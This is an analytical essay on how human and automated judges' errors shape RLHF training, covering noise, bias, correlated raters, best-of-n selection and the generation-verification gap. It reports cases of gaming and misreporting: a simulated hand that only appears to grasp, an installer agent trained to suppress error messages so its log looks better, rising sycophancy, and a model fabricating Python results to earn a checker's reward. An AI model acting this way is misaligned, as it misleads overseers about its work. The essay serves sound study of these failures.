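In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide the failings of human judges into tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF would fix, and fundamental ones, which would take a different method to solve.

Mistakes caused by haste, boredom and inattention are tractable. Raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners, and some now pass the work to a chatbot. Better working conditions and quality checks would reduce these mistakes, though not to zero. When judges see only part of what happened, the survey considers that problem tractable too, because developers could show them the rest, but it notes that presenting everything in a form people can follow may be hard.

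The fundamental errors remain no matter how much care people take. Some tasks are too difficult for people to judge even with full information and plenty of time. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, judges with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Judges can also be misled. A reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them, so training rewards a policy for anything that wins undeserved approval.

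Training on human ratings can make a model worse even when the judges' ratings are sound. Suppose the starting model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. Judges who prefer right answers will mostly prefer the confident ones, and the reward model may learn to reward confidence itself. Training would then make the policy sound confident everywhere, including where it is wrong.

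Errors cause a decline rather than a plateau when they lean towards something that lowers quality, and the survey's division doesn't identify which errors do. Careless raters can all make the same mistake, for example by favouring evasive answers because those break no rules, and a judge who finds a task hopelessly difficult may just guess.

### The robot hand

In 2017, OpenAI reported a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. This is the simplest case of a policy exploiting what its judges couldn't see. The judges saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, which gave little idea of the distance between the hand and the object, so a hand in front of the object could look much like a hand around it.

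If judges approve of both a real grasp and a hand that only appears to be grasping the object, the reward model learns to score both highly. Moving a hand into the line of sight is presumably easier than grasping the object, so the learning algorithm is likely to find that solution first. After that, the ratings provide no incentive to learn a real grasp. This can happen even if the robot has no concept of a judge and no intention to fool one.

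The hand is better evidence that training can produce false success than that it makes a model worse, because the hand couldn't grasp the object before training either. The problem is also tractable, since adding white lines to the scene solved it without making the judges more skilled.

### When the judge sees only a log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this kind of failure mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The policy acts, and the judge sees a record of some of what happened. The judge forms a belief about the rest and rates the run by its expected value under that belief. G is the true value of a run, and G_obs is the value the judge would estimate from the record.

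Standard RLHF assumes that the judge saw everything, so it trains the policy to maximise the average of G_obs, the return the judge infers from what they saw, instead of G, the true return. Lang and colleagues show this for the case where the same events always leave the same record, and the result holds even with unlimited comparisons.

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to the truly best policy:

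- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, and it looks better to the judge.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, but its true value is lower too.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student spent the whole hour explaining, the adviser would be better informed, but the project would be worse off because no time would be left to plan.

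Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, and a working copy of CUDA is worth 10 more. A failed attempt at CUDA loses the agent 5 points, or 6 if it suppresses the error message. The judge reads only the log. A successful installation always appears there, but if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have either stopped after the drivers or hidden a failure.

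Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the judge puts a 50% chance on a hidden failure whenever the log is silent. An open attempt is worth

0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5

and looks it, since the judge sees the result either way. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth only 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. When it fails, however, the judge sees a silent log and estimates its value at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. On average the attempt therefore looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, and RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. This is deceptive inflation.

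A warier judge would prevent it, because hiding no longer earns a better rating once the judge's suspicion passes five in six. But a warier judge also suspects an agent that did nothing wrong. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the judge's suspicion is 90%. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the log is silent, so to the judge it looks worth −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 and looks better, so RLHF trains the agent to overjustify, which here means making an attempt that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding one.

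| Chance that CUDA installs | Judge's suspicion | Agent's choice | True value | Value as judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| 50% | 50% | Try openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Try and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Try openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Try and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA is this unlikely to install, RLHF leads to the wrong choice however suspicious the judge is. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while a hidden attempt leaves one only when it fails, so hiding always looks better than stopping.

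Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy RLHF selects is not truly the best, and the best policy is not one RLHF would select, the selected policy must show at least one of the two failures. The theorem compares the selected policy with the best policy, not with the policy before training, so it doesn't by itself predict a decline. With a 50% chance of success, an agent that used to stop after the drivers would improve from 1 to 3 by learning to hide its errors, while an agent that used to try openly would fall from 3.5 to 3. With a 10% chance, training would lower an agent that used to stop from 1 to −2.5.

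Developers could correct for the judge's limited view if they knew how the judge interprets a silent log. In four small simulations where standard RLHF chose badly, a corrected version found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons couldn't show which kind of success the judge valued more. With real people, developers would first have to work out how each judge interprets such a log, and this may vary between judges.

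### Where the three views part

All this supports Silver and Sutton's claim that ratings can steer a system away from its best strategies. But their word "ceiling" suggests that performance rises to a limit and stays there, whereas the installer can end up worse than it began. Their remedy also needs qualifying, because the judges of the robot hand and the installer were rating things that had already happened, so waiting for the outcome didn't help. Testing the outcome directly, for instance by lifting the object or running a program that needs CUDA, would have helped.

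Casper and colleagues accept much of Leike's view too. They credit RLHF with exploiting the relative ease of recognising good behaviour, and their argument doesn't limit a policy to its judges' own skill. They differ from him on the effects of search. Leike holds that a policy that searches well finds good work its judges could never have produced. Casper and colleagues add that it may also find bad work the judges would never have thought to guard against, and that a stronger search finds more of both.

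### What limits the damage

Developers can collect fresh ratings, stop training early, or penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. Under certain conditions, each of these helps prevent the decline that can come from training a policy too long against one fixed set of ratings.

Fresh ratings help when the reward model is wrong and the judges would be right. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, using a large reward model as a simulated judge whose ratings were treated as correct. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvements got smaller after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The most reliable approach was to pool the ratings from every round and restart from the original policy each time. Policies that had already over-optimised were hard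 to correct with further training.

Because that judge couldn't be wrong, the experiment can't show whether fresh ratings correct a judge's own mistakes. More ratings from the same camera angle would presumably have kept rewarding the robot hand. Casper and colleagues warn that a reward model's errors are also hard to correct once the policy has stopped producing alternatives, because judges then have nothing better to choose.

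Early stopping works only if the model improves for a while and developers can tell when the improvement ends. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a policy trained on a fixed reward model typically improves for a while, as measured by people's real preferences, and then often gets worse. Developers can look for the turning point with new ratings if the judges can still recognise quality. If the judges can't, their approval may keep rising after the turning point, and developers need an outside test. Casper and colleagues suggest watching how far the policy has drifted, or how much several reward models' scores for its outputs differ. But reward models fitted to the same mistaken ratings may give similar scores. Early stopping also has no improvement to preserve if an installer began by making the right choice.

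The drift penalty is good at preventing gross failures. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models often learned to produce nonsense that the reward model scored highly. How well the penalty prevents subtler failures depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors become rare quickly enough as they get larger, a policy can achieve very high true quality as developers relax the penalty. If extreme errors remain fairly common, some policies can earn unlimited reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they tested appeared to be of the safer kind, but they caution that future sources of reward may not be.

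A persistent bias is different, because the penalty shrinks its effect but doesn't reverse it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this for a model's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs. Suppose the starting model endorses them in 20% of its answers, and judges prefer the agreeable answer to the correction 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. If the answers otherwise score alike, training raises the share of agreeable answers to about 29% with β at 1 and to about 97% with β at 0.1.

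The result also depends on the starting model. If it endorsed false beliefs in one answer in a thousand, a β of 1 would keep that share below 0.2%, but a β of 0.1 would raise it to about 13%. A stronger penalty also limits the improvements that judges were right to reward.

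## Which rating errors average out and which set a limit

Developers who find that their raters make mistakes can hire more raters, but only some of the mistakes will cancel out. A simple model of a judge helps explain why.

Give every output a true quality, q. The judge never sees q and has only an impression of the output, v:

v = f(q) + b + e

Here f(q) is the part of the impression that comes from real quality. The term b covers features that sway judges without adding quality, such as length or a confident tone. The term e is random noise, which varies between judges and from day to day for the same judge. Given two outputs, the judge picks the one with the higher v.

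A judge can pick the wrong output because e is large (noise), because f has stopped rising with quality (saturation), or because b outweighs a real difference in quality (bias).

### Noise

Noise increases the number of votes developers need, but it doesn't limit how accurate the majority can be. Suppose judges' only errors come from noise, and each judge picks the better of two outputs 60% of the time. If developers show the same pair to 101 judges and go with the majority, they get the right answer about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 of the votes are correct, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes is at least about two standard deviations below average.

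Developers rarely ask many people to compare the same two outputs, but a reward model can still average out random errors by pooling comparisons of different outputs that share some strength. Noise makes judges' choices split more evenly, which shrinks the gaps in reward between outputs. But if it shrinks every gap in the same proportion, developers can reduce β, the weight of the drift penalty, by that proportion and get the same policy they would have got without the noise.

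Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar result for training in which an automatic checker marks each output right or wrong. In their analysis, the outcome depends on J, the share of good outputs the checker accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. A checker that is right 60% of the time on both has a J of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. While J is positive, the model moves towards perfect accuracy, and a lower J only slows it down. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse. The researchers found the same boundary when they trained a small model to write Python and deliberately corrupted the marks it received.

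Real training runs have limited budgets, so slower learning often means a worse result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports programming runs in which the checker made random errors. When the checker was wrong about 5% of both good and bad programs, the model's best average test score was 0.892. When it was wrong about 40% of them, the best score was 0.851. This loss is larger than it looks, since a checker that guessed still gave a best score of 0.781, presumably because the model could already write many of the programs. The checker with 40% errors therefore kept nearly two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that the checker with 5% errors gave. The runs all used the same random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

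*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic marking and found that random errors mostly slow learning, with some exceptions. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the marks flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with correct marks. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of marks were flipped, although correct answers were still more likely than wrong ones to be marked correct, by 40 percentage points (J = 0.4).

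### Chess players who blunder separately

People's errors can also cancel out without a vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The first two networks both reached a rating of about 1500, although the researchers had trained them only to imitate.

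The result depended on how the researchers chose moves from the networks' predictions. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest scatter among several blunders, a network that samples moves in proportion to its predictions will blunder as often as the players do. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a network can't outperform the best player it copies. They got better play by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely moves. At a temperature near zero, the network almost always plays the most popular move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players. Much of the benefit came from relatively few positions.

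The 1500 network did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves vary less, so a vote has fewer separate mistakes to remove. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. Their counts of moves in common positions support this, though they couldn't check most middle-game positions because these occur only once in the data.

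This is good evidence that independent errors cancel, but the networks learned from moves, not ratings. The researchers also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers trained a language model on statements by 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*). The model answered over 80% of questions correctly. Each expert's wrong answers were drawn at random from many possibilities, so the right answer usually still got the most votes. A comparison of two outputs has only one wrong answer, so when judges are right less than half the time, the wrong answer gets most of the votes.

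### The price of a small difference

Noise becomes expensive when two outputs are close. If judges prefer the better one with probability 1/2 + δ, developers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²)

independent comparisons to detect the preference. This allows a 5% risk of finding a preference where none exists and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A 60% preference takes about 196 comparisons, a 55% preference about 780, and a 51% preference about 19,600. Halving the margin quadruples the cost.

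Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined how often real comparisons are this close, mostly using data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. Of 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, six (17.6%) had votes that split 60–40 or closer. The median split among those six was about 57–43, which takes about 500 votes to detect with 90% probability, more than Arena pairs typically receive. Close splits made up 14% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images and 41% in one of computer code.

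In Lee's Arena figures, the median well-sampled pair splits about 82–18 and needs only 26 votes. This doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that most comparisons have small margins. Lee attributes the wide margins to selection, because clear contrasts tend to attract more votes. Two versions of one model from consecutive weeks of training would presumably be much closer.

Changing how votes are divided among types of prompt doesn't help much. Lee proves that when all types are about equally informative, no division does substantially better than one proportional to how common each type is. Choosing better prompts helps more. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks, results for the same pairs of models varied about a third less from prompt to prompt than on Arena.

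Training can pick up smaller preferences than a contest between two models can, because it pools evidence from many pairs. If the two summaries in every pair differed in some feature, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published would be more than enough to detect a 51% preference for it, even if the feature were useless.

### Saturation

The purest form of judgement ceiling occurs when f rises with quality up to some level and is flat above it. For example, a judge who can follow only the first page of a proof will form the same impression of two proofs that differ only on page nine. Any preference between them is noise, so even a million votes will split evenly.

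Judges who see no difference between two outputs are hard to distinguish from judges who see a very small one. If 1,000 votes split 510 to 490, the judges may see no difference, or they may slightly favour the better output. Developers would need about twenty times as many votes to find out. They may therefore run out of money for ratings while their model is still somewhat below the level at which judges stop seeing improvements. Lee warns against reading an inconclusive comparison as evidence that two models are equal.

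Saturation also makes small biases matter more. When f no longer separates two outputs, a rater's slight preference for longer answers can decide the comparison, and training will then push the model toward longer answers.

### Bias

Suppose a certain kind of bad answer sounds so confident that judges pick the better answer only 45% of the time. A majority vote of 101 judges would then be right only about 16% of the time, so developers would do better to ask one judge chosen at random. With 1,001 judges, the majority would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

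| Accuracy of one judge | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |

This problem can occur even when average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on ordinary pairs, which make up three-quarters of the total, and only 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is 60%, the same as that of the purely noisy judges. But the majority of 101 such judges will be right on almost all the ordinary pairs and almost none of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy will therefore be about 75%, compared with 98% for the noisy judges, and adding more judges won't raise it.

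A bias does much less harm once somebody has measured it. If developers know that judges are right only 45% of the time on some kind of pair, they can reverse those verdicts and be right 55% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to correct AI judges. For example, an AI judge might flag 90% of a model's bad answers and 20% of its good ones. If it flags 37.5% of all the answers, the true failure rate must be 25%, because 0.9 × 25% + 0.2 × 75% = 37.5%. No correction can help if a judge flags good and bad answers equally often, because its verdicts then give no information about which answers are bad.

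Feng and colleagues estimate the AI judge's error rates from a small set of answers that people have labelled, treating those labels as correct. To correct for the people's own errors in the same way, developers would need labels from someone more reliable, and on the hardest tasks there may be no such person. The correction also gives only an overall failure rate and can't identify which answers the judge got wrong.

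### When judges make the same mistakes

The majority-vote calculation assumes that judges err independently. If the correlation between any two votes is ρ, then n votes carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 101 votes are worth about nine, and no number of votes is worth more than ten. Even a tiny correlation matters when the difference is small. In Lee's calculation, detecting a 55% preference with 90% probability takes 1,051 independent votes. If ρ is 0.0001, it takes 1,174. If ρ is 0.001, no number is enough, because even an unlimited number of votes would be worth only 1,000 independent ones.

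Lee found almost no correlation among Arena votes on the same prompt, which is unsurprising because few prompts recur. But this check can't detect a taste that all visitors share, because a shared taste shifts the average vote without making votes on the same prompt more alike than votes on different prompts.

AI judges seem to share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading AI judges are worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44 between the judges' errors.

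Human judges also have many reasons to make the same mistakes. They read the same instructions, see a screen that leaves out the same details, and work under the same time pressure. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions about a topic. A hundred raters who have never studied statistics may all accept the same plausible mistake in a data analysis, and a hundred more like them will probably accept it too. One statistician would be more useful, provided that developers send such questions to her instead of just counting her vote with the rest. In a second experiment, Abreu and colleagues found that a model could become accurate even when each simulated expert knew at most a tenth of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

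### Picking the best of many outputs

Best-of-n searches for the highest v among many outputs, so it puts more strain on the judge than a single comparison does. To work out how much it gains, measure q and v in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

q = r × v + u

where u has an average of zero and doesn't depend on v. Choosing the output with the highest v therefore leaves the average of u at zero, and

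expected q of the winner = r × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

A perfect judge choosing the best of 100 draws gains, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations of quality. A judge whose ratings correlate with quality at r = 0.5 gains about 1.25, roughly what a perfect judge would gain by choosing from six.

In this model, a judge who picks the better of two random outputs 60% of the time has an r of about 0.31, and the gain from 100 draws is about 0.77. If developers average the impressions of 101 such judges and their errors are independent, r rises to about 0.96 and the gain to 2.4. But if all the judges share about a tenth of the variance in their errors, r never gets much above 0.7, and the gain stays below about 1.8.

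Even with a low r, the gain keeps growing slowly as n increases, so there is no ceiling here. This assumes that v follows q as closely among the best outputs as among ordinary ones, and saturation breaks that assumption. A correlation measured on everyday work may therefore overstate how well judges can choose among excellent work.

### Rare but very large errors

The normal distribution also makes enormous errors extremely unlikely. A judge could instead rate outputs perfectly except for one in a thousand, chosen regardless of quality. He rates these far above all the others, by amounts that vary so widely that quality no longer matters to their scores. This judge would pick the better of two random outputs 99.9% of the time.

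| Outputs to choose from | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with a noisy judge (60% accurate) | Gain with the judge who is rarely fooled (99.9% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.48 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.19 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 outputs to choose from, at least one will almost certainly fool him, and the winner will be no better on average than one picked at random. The noisy judge now does better, even though he is wrong on 40% of pairs.

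Kwa and colleagues, whose results on the drift penalty depended on how rare extreme errors are, prove that the effect of selecting high-scoring outputs depends on this too. They treat the score as true quality plus an independent error and look at the average quality of outputs that score above a cutoff. If the error has a heavy enough tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than exceptional quality, this average falls back to that of random outputs as the cutoff rises, because an extreme score is then far more likely to come from a huge error than from outstanding work. If the tail is light enough, as in a normal distribution, the average rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

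Light tails give no such guarantee when the size of the errors depends on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality is normally distributed and the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs. For outputs within one standard deviation of average, the score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of two. The scores are unbiased, since the errors average zero at every level of quality, but the outputs with the most extreme scores are almost all mediocre. Only about one output in a billion is truly six standard deviations above average, while about one mediocre output in 700 has its score inflated by six or more.

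Kwa and colleagues think that errors depend on quality in practice. They say this is probably why earlier researchers saw over-optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. Their tests included 16,000 sampled answers, which could easily miss an error that occurs once in a million. They therefore also searched for texts with extreme rewards and found only modest rewards, though they couldn't search every possible text.

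Capping scores stops any single error from dominating. But every output that would have scored above the cap then gets the same score, which is another form of saturation.

### Errors that grow during training

A rare rating error can become common during training, because the model learns to produce whatever triggers it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planting errors in the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the model learned to avoid that format.

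The damage was much worse when the checker accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" earned full marks, and 0.6% when "python" did. With "Certainly", the model began with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly, but rewarding the word left little training signal for further improvement. With "python", it wrote code and made up the result.

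These outcomes depended on how often the model already used the trigger word and how much reward the word added. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict them, and collapse could follow even when that rate was very low. When a trigger word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry in models that grade their own answers. At the same overall error rate, wrongly accepting answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting them, and errors that depended on the model's own outputs did more harm than independent ones. Correcting some of the wrong acceptances helped more than correcting all of the wrong rejections.

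These experiments used automatic marking, and human raters would presumably notice if every answer suddenly contained made-up Python results. They are less likely to object if answers become slightly more confident each week, because no single answer would look wrong.

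## Where judging is easier than producing, and where it is not

How often a judge picks the wrong output depends as much on the task as on the judge. Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation is therefore more useful as something to measure for each task than as a general law. One way to measure it is to collect several attempts at a task, let the judge choose among them, and compare the quality of the chosen attempts with the average. If the chosen attempts are no better, the judge can't yet judge that task, even if judging it should be easy in theory.

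Researchers have mostly compared judging with producing in language models, often using the same model for both. The results may not carry over to people, who have different knowledge and blind spots.

### Producing, choosing and explaining

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, split judging into two skills: telling that an answer is bad, and saying what is wrong with it. They trained OpenAI language models to summarise what a passage says about a given topic, to estimate whether a summary contains a flaw, and to write a critique naming the flaw. Each model learned all three tasks together, so in principle it could draw on the same knowledge for each. The researchers then measured three quantities on one scale:

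- G, for generator, is the average quality of a single summary.
- D, for discriminator, is the quality when the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it rates less likely to be flawed.
- C, for critique, is the quality when the model criticises both summaries, people rate how serious the criticisms are, and the summary with the milder criticism wins.

One version of the scale measures how often the chosen summary beats an ordinary one. On this version, G is 50%, and even a perfect chooser scores only 75%, because half the time the summary it chooses is the one it is compared with, which counts as a tie.

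D and C were both higher than G, except on tasks the models couldn't do at all, so the models could usually tell which of their own answers was worse. Models chose better than they could explain on summaries and on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. On summaries, the difference was no smaller for larger models. Critiques worked better than yes-or-no verdicts on six-digit addition and reading comprehension questions.

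Critiques had an advantage in this comparison because people (or, for the puzzles and sums, a program with the answers) checked whether each one was valid, so a model could gain by guessing at flaws. Nobody checked its yes-or-no verdicts before using them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that verdicts on summaries may have had a different advantage, because a model could recognise a careless writer's style and mark the summary down without finding a flaw in it.

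RLHF needs only the skill that D measures, because a rater who prefers one answer doesn't have to say why. But nobody else can check a preference given without a reason. The summary results also depend on the labelers' own opinions of quality, so a flaw that all the labelers missed would not have lowered any of the three scores.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the same idea into a single number, the generation-verification gap:

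gap = accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps − accuracy of all the answers

They also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. If choosing among answers raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is a quarter. For each question, they drew 128 answers from a model, had a model score each one, and kept the high-scoring answers.

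On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own work, although they got some answers right. With the most stable scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation that had gone into a model's initial training. Two other tasks gave very different results for models in the Qwen2 family, whose sizes are in billions of parameters:

| Task | Accuracy, 7B model | Gain from choosing | Accuracy, 72B model | Gain from choosing |
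|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 41.5% | 0.3 points |
| 4 × 4 sudoku | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On trivia questions, checking hardly helped models of any size. A model that doesn't know who wrote a song has little basis for checking its own guess, because recalling the fact and recognising it rely on the same memory.

The sudoku result is more surprising, because sudoku is a textbook example of a problem with easily checked solutions, yet only the largest models gained from checking. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked during training but very little sudoku. Complexity theory gives the number of steps an ideal checker needs, but a particular judge may be unable to carry them out.

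Song and colleagues also paired different producers with different verifiers. The gap grew when only the verifier was stronger and shrank when only the producer was stronger, because a stronger producer's remaining mistakes were harder to detect. We would expect this pattern if producers were approaching the limit of what their verifiers could judge. When models repeatedly trained on answers they had approved themselves, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds.

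### Models that write better than they choose

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on thirteen language datasets, testing both writing an answer and picking the right one from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing and lost to them at picking. On seven, both models did. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People remained accurate in both cases.

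The paradox is about how models compare with people. Someone who writes at an expert's level can normally also tell a good answer from a bad one, and these models often couldn't. This doesn't show that judging was harder for the models than writing, because the two scores aren't on the same scale. Making the wrong options harder to rule out lowers the score for picking but doesn't change the score for writing. The writing scores also came from crowd workers, who may have missed flaws in fluent text. They often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones for their length and elegance.

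Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Where Research Ideation Begins*, which tested whether models can identify the limitation of a research paper that later researchers set out to fix. The smallest model in the Qwen3 family picked the real limitation from a list with seven invented ones 14.8% of the time, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The largest, with over fifty times as many parameters, did so 36.8% of the time. But when the models had to name limitations themselves, size made no consistent difference.

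That asymmetry favours Leike's principle, though a judge that is wrong more than 60% of the time is still weak. The asymmetry was also easy to change. When Zhao and colleagues trained an 8B model on limitations that later papers had taken up, its score for naming limitations rose from 0.20 to 0.45 out of 1, according to an AI judge that had no role in the training. The gap therefore depends on the model's training as well as the nature of the task. The scoring is also harsh, because a sensible limitation that nobody pursued counts as a miss.

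### Judging what one cannot fix

If judging depended entirely on the ability to produce, a judge could only guess on problems it couldn't solve. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested something close to this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took good answers to hard questions and had a model plant an error in each. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts loses its condition, so it would delete every account. A larger and a smaller model then tried to repair the answers, with and without a hint from a simulated user.

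To test judging, the researchers had the larger model compare pairs of repairs by the smaller model. In each pair, only the repair made with a hint had fixed the error, so they knew which one the larger model should prefer. It preferred the fixed version in 87.7% of pairs when it could repair the same answer without a hint, and in 72.2% when it had needed a hint.

The drop of about 15 points is substantial, but 72% is still much better than guessing, so these models, at least, retained some ability to judge beyond the limit of their own skill. The experiment doesn't show that being unable to fix an error causes misjudgement, because an obscure error would be harder both to fix and to judge. The errors were also small and artificial.

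Better writing made judging harder here as well. When a stronger model compared the larger model's repairs, it preferred the fixed version in only 54.6% of the 205 cases where the hint had made the difference, versus 80.9% with the smaller model's repairs.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that judging is easier than producing. In his 2022 post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that people who cite P and NP in its favour rely on a biased sample, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Everyday experience may be biased in the same way, since people prefer to buy or outsource things whose quality they can assess.

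His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. This is easy, since the program can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will halt. Judging is harder here because the judge has to handle any program, including ones much harder to understand than the one a writer would choose.

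Judging can also be harder than producing in practical work. Suppose a client hires a contractor to write part of an app and receives a lot of code. A competent contractor can stick to constructions he knows are safe, but the client doesn't know whether he did and has to check every place where a security hole could be. Software can prove that a program meets a specification, but writing a complete specification may take as much work as writing the program.

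In the formula that Irving and colleagues use for judging, the policy needs to find one answer x that the judge accepts. Wentworth's cases put a second condition inside the judge's task:

x is safe if, for every input i, x behaves well on i

One failing input is enough to refute a claim that something works on every input, but successful inputs prove it only if they cover every case. Judging can therefore be harder than producing, because the judge has to rule out every flaw while the producer needs only one approach that works.

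Critics reply that a judge doesn't have to accept work he can't follow. He can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt, or demand a proof with it. A proof can make judging much easier. For example, a producer can quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the judge can quickly check by computer that each is prime and that their product is the given number.

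A judge who rejects everything he can't follow will also reject good work that is beyond him, much as Go professionals might have rejected move 37. His competence can therefore still limit what the AI learns. Some claims, such as that a plan contains no hidden message, may have no short proof. The policy may also learn to write programs that seem obvious but aren't, particularly if training rewards it for winning the judge's approval.

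Another reply is that judging a specific complaint is much easier than finding one. Leike gives the example of a code base written by a model, where people would miss subtle bugs but could confirm a bug that another model pointed out. However, confirming reported bugs can't show that none remain, and two bugs may be easy to fix separately but hard to fix together.

In RLHF, a rater only compares two outputs, so he can miss many flaws and still be right more often than not. Experiments by Saunders and colleagues give a rough idea of how often people miss flaws. They asked some labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect, and asked others to find everything wrong with them. With no help and no time limit, the second group found the planted flaw 27% of the time.

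Suppose such a labeler compares a flawed summary with a sound one and guesses whenever he misses the flaw. He will prefer the sound one about 64% of the time (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5), which is enough to train on. But if the flawed summary reads better, and he prefers it whenever he misses the flaw, he will be right only 27% of the time. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest where flawed work looks better than sound work, or where a single missed flaw matters more than average quality, as in computer security.

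### 722 manuscripts

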